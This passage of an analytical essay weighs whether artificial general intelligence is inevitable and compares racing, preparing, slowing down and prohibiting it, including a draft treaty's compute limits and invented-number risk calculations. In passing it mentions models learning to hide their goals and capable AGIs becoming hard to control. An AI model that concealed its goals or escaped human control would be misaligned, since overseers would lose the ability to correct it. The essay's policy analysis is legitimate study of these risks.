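| Prepare for it | It may well arrive | No preparation would help |
| Slow it down or change the order | People can change the date, if not the outcome | The extra time goes to waste |
| Prohibit it | Governments can prevent it for as long as it is dangerous | Somebody builds it in secret or in open defiance |

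Preparation is compatible with all the others.

### Building it first

The newsletter Obsolete sums up the reasoning inside AI companies as "if we don’t, someone else will do it – less responsibly, of course". Altman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, James O’Sullivan reads such statements as also implying that only OpenAI is responsible enough to do the job.

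The plan to have a careful company build AGI before a careless one does depends on a strong form of inevitability, because it fails if the nearest rival is decades behind or would stop if asked. The careful company's caution must also reduce the risk by more than its haste increases it. Suppose a careless company is certain to build AGI unless a careful one builds it first, and the chance of disaster is 0.30 if the careless company wins and 0.15 if the careful one does. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 0.30 to 0.225. But if its entry makes both companies less careful, so that their risks rise to 0.40 and 0.25, the overall risk is 0.325, which is higher than if it had stayed out.

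The military case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that the winner would gain a decisive advantage and that states act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that, on those assumptions, a race defeats itself because it makes war between great powers, loss of control over the machines, and damage to liberal democracy more likely. A government that expects to be at its rival's mercy next year, for example, has a reason to attack before then. This is a good argument against racing for supremacy, but it has less force against a company that only wants profits, and it doesn't show that one side would be safe if it stopped alone.

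Another version replaces the race with a single builder. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes an international project with a monopoly on developing AGI, designed so that the leading country cannot become a dictatorship. The model is Intelsat, through which many countries jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. But governments that could enforce a monopoly on AGI could also enforce a ban, because either way they would have to find and stop any unauthorised builder. Supporters of the project therefore cannot defend it by saying that nobody can stop AGI.

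### Preparing for its arrival

In November 2026 the United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said there that the aim was to make sure people's ability to manage AI keeps pace with it, not "to stop innovation or spread fear". The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that "the horse has already bolted from the stables". The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that Guterres wants countries to agree by 2027 on a framework for managing the risks, with independent oversight.

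Preparation also includes better security against theft and research on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue what people intend. It might include new taxes and welfare payments if machines take most jobs. Deutsch's unusual proposal to give AGIs full legal rights is also a form of preparation.

The case for preparing for AGI does not depend on AGI being inevitable. Householders insure against fires that will probably never happen, and a government can sensibly prepare for AGI even if the chance of it arriving is one in ten. People who think AGI is inevitable also tend to favour preparation, but because they see nothing else to do.

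The main doubt is whether preparation can work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that attackers may get ahead of defenders even where defence eventually wins. For example, AI could become able to break into important computer systems before engineers finish securing them. Some weapons, perhaps biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to defend against. Scher and his colleagues, who work at MIRI, also doubt the popular hope that early AGIs will do the alignment research. Those systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and any that are capable enough may already be hard to control.

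Their point about attackers is persuasive after the break-ins of 2026. Their argument is weaker when they call it "overwhelmingly likely" that superintelligence will bring at least one catastrophic technology too difficult to defend against, because they are predicting inventions nobody has made.

### Slowing down and changing the order

Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should try to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. It fits his later conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability as long as research continues, because they can still choose the order and develop protections before the dangers arrive.

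For AI, this might mean funding software that finds and repairs security flaws before anyone builds a machine that can exploit them all. It might also mean learning to read a model's goals from its internal workings before models become good at hiding them. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) sees superintelligence, like genetic engineering and nanotechnology, as one case of a recurring challenge. Each gives people more power to improve the world and to damage it, and he asks how to supply enough safety as that power grows.

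Dangerous and protective research often overlap. Software that helps a bank's engineers find security flaws will also help thieves find them. Researchers learned to train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers partly in the hope of making AI safer, and the same method helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

A general slowdown doesn't require sorting good research from bad. Examples include Amodei's hope for "an extra year or two" and the calls to rein in the race that world leaders made at the UN in September 2026. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the UN calls but wrote that "the urgency of our shared situation requires practical solutions". Supporters of a slowdown can accept that AGI will come some day, as long as they deny that it is inevitable within a particular number of years.

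### Prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The statement had 71,390 signatures by July 2026.

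The signatories want governments to keep the ban until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in", so the ban would have no fixed end date. The text does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or what counts as buy-in. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organisers object that companies are pursuing the technology "without guardrails, oversight, or broad public consent".

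Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should not wait for "another warning shot". One reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty describes how a ban might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that as many other countries as possible would join. Its main rules are these:

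1. Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest known run used about 500 times as much.
2. Inspectors must approve and monitor any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored building.
4. Nobody may do research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the other rules harder to enforce.

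Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed in low-precision arithmetic, they would take about two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so someone cheating with one small cluster would make slow progress.

The ban on research is the most controversial rule, and Scher and colleagues say they regret having to propose it. They need it because better methods keep reducing the computation that training takes. If that computation falls by a factor of three each year, as they assume, a model as good as today's largest could be trained within the limit in six years, and in ten its developer would not need approval. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is also close to Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation a human brain performs in thirty years, so a program that learned as efficiently as a person might become an AGI without exceeding it.

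By one estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere. In response to the objection that some countries will refuse to join a halt, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could detect and deter builders outside it. Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a project directly.

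The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree on which methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They agree with many AI developers that superintelligence could come soon if nobody acts, but disagree with them about whether such action is possible.

They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this when they published the agreement in conference proceedings in July. The plan may also have weakened with time. They wanted to halt progress before AI could automate AI research because, after that, governments would have to control the use of finished models as well as the training of new ones. By September, Amodei was writing that AI was already helping substantially to build its successors. A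 coalition starting now might need those more intrusive controls, and it could not recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

A treaty that lets inspectors track chips and question researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close. If it is a century away, people would live under inspections for decades to prevent a danger that few of them would have lived to see.

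### What restraint and preparation are worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether AGI is inevitable. Suppose AGI has a 0.9 chance of arriving within 30 years, or 0.6 if governments restrain its development. If it arrives, the chance of disaster is 0.30, or 0.15 if people have prepared. The overall risk of disaster is the product of these two probabilities.

| Policy | Restraint can lower the chance of arrival | Arrival is certain whatever anyone does |
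|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Restraint only | 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Preparation only | 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 | 0.15 |

If restraint can lower the chance of arrival, it removes a third of the risk, with or without preparation. If arrival is certain, restraint alone does not reduce the risk, but preparation still halves it. Someone who wrongly believes that AGI is inevitable will therefore prepare but not pursue restraint, leaving the risk at 0.135 instead of 0.09.

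Many experts think the chance of a catastrophe is lower than 0.30. Scher and colleagues cite aggregated estimates of around 0.10 for human extinction. If the chance of catastrophe after AGI arrives were 0.10, every figure in the table would be a third as large, and the policies would rank in the same order.

The table leaves out the date of arrival, which can matter even when arrival is certain. Suppose each decade of preparation halves the risk, from 0.30 with none to 0.15 after ten years and 0.075 after twenty. If AGI is certain to arrive but restraint delays it from ten years away to twenty, the risk falls by half because people have more time to prepare. On the same assumption, a delay of six weeks, like Anthropic's winter pause, would lower a risk of 0.15 by about a tenth of a percentage point if people used the time well. It would not lower the risk at all if safety researchers had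 nothing useful to study during the delay.

Delaying AGI could also lead to deaths, because AGI might cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would prevent one death in ten, a ten-year delay would lead to about 60 million deaths. If the delay also lowered the risk of a disaster that kills everyone from 15% to 7.5%, it would save, on average, about 600 million of the eight billion people now alive, so it would easily be worth it. But if AGI would prevent half of all deaths, and the delay lowered the risk by only one percentage point, it would lead to about 300 million deaths and save about 80 million people.

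### Forecasts instead of certainty

Forecasts fall well short of certainty. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in the spring of 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by then (half of 80%). The survey's standard for AGI was demanding: a machine better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The survey also predates GPT-6 Astra, so the experts may now expect AGI sooner.

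The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". By AGI he means a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas, which is closer to superintelligence. His reason, borrowed from the philosopher John Haugeland, is that computers "don't give a damn", meaning they cannot make moral commitments to the people and institutions around them. He may be right, but a machine might design a better missile or win an election campaign without caring about either, so his reason is too weak to support a probability near zero.

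In a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies. This result leaves open whether another method might work.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would not show whether AGI is inevitable. Two experts could both give it an 80% chance this century for different reasons. One might think that developers are certain to succeed unless governments stop them, and that governments have a 20% chance of doing so. The other might think there is a 20% chance that AGI is technically out of reach, and that otherwise it will come whatever governments do. Only the first has reason to lobby for a ban. A government choosing between restraint and preparation would learn more by asking each expert for two forecasts, one assuming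 a serious international ban and one assuming none.

### Who gains from the claim

Some critics treat the claim that AGI is inevitable mainly as a political act. O’Sullivan writes that inevitability is "manufactured through specific choices about funding, attention and legitimacy". When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he thinks they mean "you can’t stop us". People who accept the claim no longer ask whether anyone should build AGI, and unknowingly leave its future to a small group of technologists. The AI Now Institute similarly argues that talk of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect workers, patients and schoolchildren.

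O'Sullivan also explains how the prophecy could fulfil itself. Investors put money into AGI because it seems near. Researchers join the companies that receive this money, and other approaches to AI lose both funding and researchers. Governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own firms. These responses make AGI more likely, which seems to confirm the prophecy.

Of the five conditions for inevitability, belief can help ensure that somebody tries to build AGI and that nobody stops them, but it cannot make AGI possible or affordable. The AI Now Institute itself recounts an example. In the 1980s the American government, driven by military hopes and the fear that Japan would dominate AI, spent about a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative that did not produce general machine intelligence.

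Talk of a race may be more powerful than talk of AGI. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including pressure to neglect safety and a greater chance of conflict, and looks for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh later helped trace how the race narrative reached Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on that work, describes technology companies promoting the narrative in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

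Talk of an inevitable AGI race can start one even when each side would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. If each government keeps hearing that its rival is racing, both will race.

A claim can be true even if it benefits the people who make it. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. O'Sullivan's theory that warnings of catastrophe serve the builders also fits some warnings poorly. When 71,390 people ask governments to ban a company's main product, that does little to help the company attract investment or keep regulation light.

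Another reply is that planning for AGI is a form of insurance and does not imply consent, just as a town can build a sea wall without agreeing to be flooded. The comparison is fair up to a point, but preparing for AGI, unlike building a sea wall, might make the event itself more likely. O'Sullivan thinks safety teams give their companies "moral cover" and absorb criticism that might otherwise slow the companies down.

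In the example with invented numbers, suppose preparation reassured the public so much that governments gave up restraint, raising the chance of arrival from 0.6 to 0.9, but also cut the chance of disaster afterwards from 0.30 to 0.15. The overall risk would still fall, from 0.18 to 0.135. If the preparation were mostly for show and cut the chance of disaster only to 0.25, the overall risk would rise to 0.225. Under these assumptions, preparation that leads a society to give up restraint reduces the overall risk only if it brings the chance of disaster after arrival below 0.20.

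### Whether safety researchers overlook prevention

In a related criticism, Borretti says most AI safety researchers believe that superintelligence is inevitable and would be wonderful if it went well, and that each belief protects the other from doubt. As a result, he argues, they search for a way to make it safe and never consider that there may be none. In his paraphrase, the typical safety organisation's website says that superhuman AI will arrive within a few years and that the organisation's staff are working to make sure this goes right.

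Borretti's example of an insoluble problem is a world in which machines do all the work and the state supports everyone. The state would not need its citizens as workers or taxpayers, and with a superintelligence watching each of them, it would not have to fear a revolt. He thinks that no law or institution could protect people for long then, and that the only solution is not to build the machines.

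He may be too pessimistic about institutions. Norway's government earns enough from oil and gas to depend less on its citizens' taxes, yet it remains democratic and generous. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, its people still work, and no machine reads their messages. Some oil-rich states without that history treat their people far worse. The comparison suggests that institutions can survive such wealth if they are already strong, which supports delaying AGI as much as preparing for it.

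The charge is wrong as a description of the whole field. MIRI is one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and its researchers wrote the most detailed proposal for prevention. Borretti quotes Nate Soares on how good an aligned superintelligence would be, but Soares is MIRI's president and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a worldwide halt. His hope for superintelligence eventually is consistent with wanting to stop anyone from building it now.

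The charge better fits researchers who work inside AI companies or take the companies' timetable as given. They could answer that they know how to test models but not how to negotiate treaties, and that somebody should prepare in case prevention fails. This is a good answer if preparation works, because preparation would then lower the risk with or without restraint. If Borretti is right that preparation cannot work, the chance of disaster after AGI arrives stays at 0.30, and their effort would be better spent on preventing its arrival.
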